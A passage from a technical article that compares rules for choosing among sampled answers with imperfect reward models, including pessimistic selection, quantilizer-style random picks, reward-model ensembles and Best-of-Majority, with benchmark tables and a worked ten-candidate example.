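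Both rules were tested on GSM8K, with answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and reward models of four sizes. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer, with margins of error of about one point.

| Size of reward model | 1.4B | 2B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| Pessimistic selection | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |

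Pessimistic selection prevented a loss with the worst judge and made no clear difference with the two best. The comparison also favours pessimistic selection, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β but kept n at 8,192. With the worst judge, best-of-n would probably have done better at a smaller n.

### A 2026 reply

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the earlier analysis, which Block co-authored, measured the wrong things. They replace average quality with the win rate against a single draw, and squared error with the share of random pairs that the judge ranks wrongly. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n picks.

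Tuned best-of-n is provably optimal by these measures, up to a logarithmic factor. The cases where it seemed to perform badly depended on rare answers with very large differences in quality. Such answers hardly affect the win rate, because a narrow loss counts the same as a large one.

The reply therefore limits the earlier result but doesn't refute it. The win rate may be a reasonable goal for summaries or chat, but it is a poor one for customer letters if one in a thousand promises a million-pound refund.

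According to both papers, best-of-n can fail when n is too large. If e is the share of pairs that the judge ranks wrongly, the new limit on the loss includes a term that grows as n × e × ln(1/e). For a judge with 70% accuracy, that term is already above 1 at n = 3. A win rate can't fall by more than 1, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing n with an ordinary reward model.

Sriraman and Block propose stopping the decline by picking at random from the top 1/M of the candidates. This is the quantilizer's rule, though they derive it differently and don't cite Taylor. The loss caused by the judge's errors is at most about M × e, and drawing more candidates doesn't increase it. They prove that pessimistic selection can do far worse than this rule on win rate. They report no experiments, and they expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where people can tune n.

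### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to score each candidate with several reward models and use the average or the lowest score. In the ten-candidate example, the lower of A's and B's scores is 3.1 for the answer 90 and 7.1 for candidate 5, so candidate 5, which is correct, wins. It also wins on the average. But if A had no maximum score and had given the answer 90 a score of 12, that answer would have won on the average, while candidate 5 would still have won on the lowest score.

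Using the lowest score protects against an error by one judge, but it wastes information when the errors are ordinary noise. Five independent judges with a ρ of 0.6 each have a combined ρ of 0.86 if we average their scores, but only about 0.75 if we take the lowest.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the reward models disagreed, almost eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't remove it, because the reward models often make the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their reward models had been pretrained separately than when the models differed only in their final training.

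Each added reward model requires one more score per candidate. Adding models helps more when their errors are more independent, as with panels of language-model judges. If B had also given 90 a high score, combining it with A would not have helped.

### Combining votes with scores

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines voting, which ignores the judge, with best-of-n, which ignores how often the model gives each answer. The method groups the samples by final answer and drops every answer that makes up less than a share α of the samples. It then returns the remaining answer with the highest average score. With an α of 20%, only the answers 12 and 15 remain in the ten-candidate example. Their average scores are 7.1 and 5.55, so the method returns 12, which is correct.

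Dropping rare answers helps because the judge's error on a common answer can't be very large. If an answer makes up a share s of the model's output, the judge's error on it is at most ε/√s, because a larger error would by itself push the average squared error above ε². With ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.16 for an answer the model gives 10% of the time and 0.5 for one it gives 1% of the time.

Di and colleagues prove that the method is optimal up to logarithmic factors and that drawing more candidates doesn't make it worse. The proof assumes that there is one right answer and that α is three quarters of the model's chance of giving it. Nobody knows that chance in advance, so α needs tuning too.

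In one test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered each MATH-500 problem 500 times, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. Best-of-n was right on 83.6% of problems, a majority vote on 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority on 86.0% to 87.4%, depending on α. At its best, Best-of-Majority solved only five more problems than the vote, and even that may overstate the gain because Di and colleagues compared the values of α on these same problems.

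Best-of-Majority's advantage over best-of-n was more consistent. On problems from the 2024 AIME, best-of-n tended to become less accurate as n rose from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-Majority did not decline significantly, and it beat both alternatives from 200 samples onwards.

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) also combines votes with scores. Its judges only output a score, so they are quick to run but often weak by themselves. Combined with voting, they gave up to 15.3% higher accuracy on the 2025 AIME for the same computation than judges that wrote out their checks.

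These methods need answers that a program can match, such as numbers. They don't work when the task is to write a letter, because the model almost never writes the same letter twice.

### What caution costs

If 90 had been the right answer in the ten-candidate example, it would have been a rare correct solution to a hard problem, and A would have identified it. The table gives each rule's chance of returning the right answer in this case and the original one.

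| Rule | If 12 is right | If 90 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 30% | 10% |
| Plain best-of-10 | 0% | 100% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 0% |
| Random pick from the top three, or a cap of 7 | 67% | 33% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 3 | 35% | 29% |
| Pessimistic selection, β = 1 | 50% | 44% |
| Lowest of A's and B's scores | 100% | 0% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 20% | 100% | 0% |

Every rule that protects against an overrated 90 also fails to return a correct 90 at least some of the time. A's scores are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those scores can reduce one risk only by increasing the other. The two rules that always return 12 when it is right use more information, but they depend on B being right about 90 or on correct answers being common.

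With a good judge, picking at random from the top 10% instead of taking the top-scoring answer loses more as n grows. Under joint normality, the random pick gains at most 1.75ρσ on average, while plain best-of-1,000 gains 3.24ρσ. Dropping rare answers also does harm on hard problems with a reliable verifier. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, an α of 1% will almost always discard the solution, even when a proof checker could have confirmed it.

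A small labelled test can help decide whether a cautious selection rule is worthwhile. For each prompt, the system generates as many candidates as it will use in practice, and the true quality of the top-scored one is compared with that of a random pick from the next few. If the top-scored candidates are clearly better, cautious rules would lose quality. If they are worse, picking from a larger top fraction of the candidates should help.
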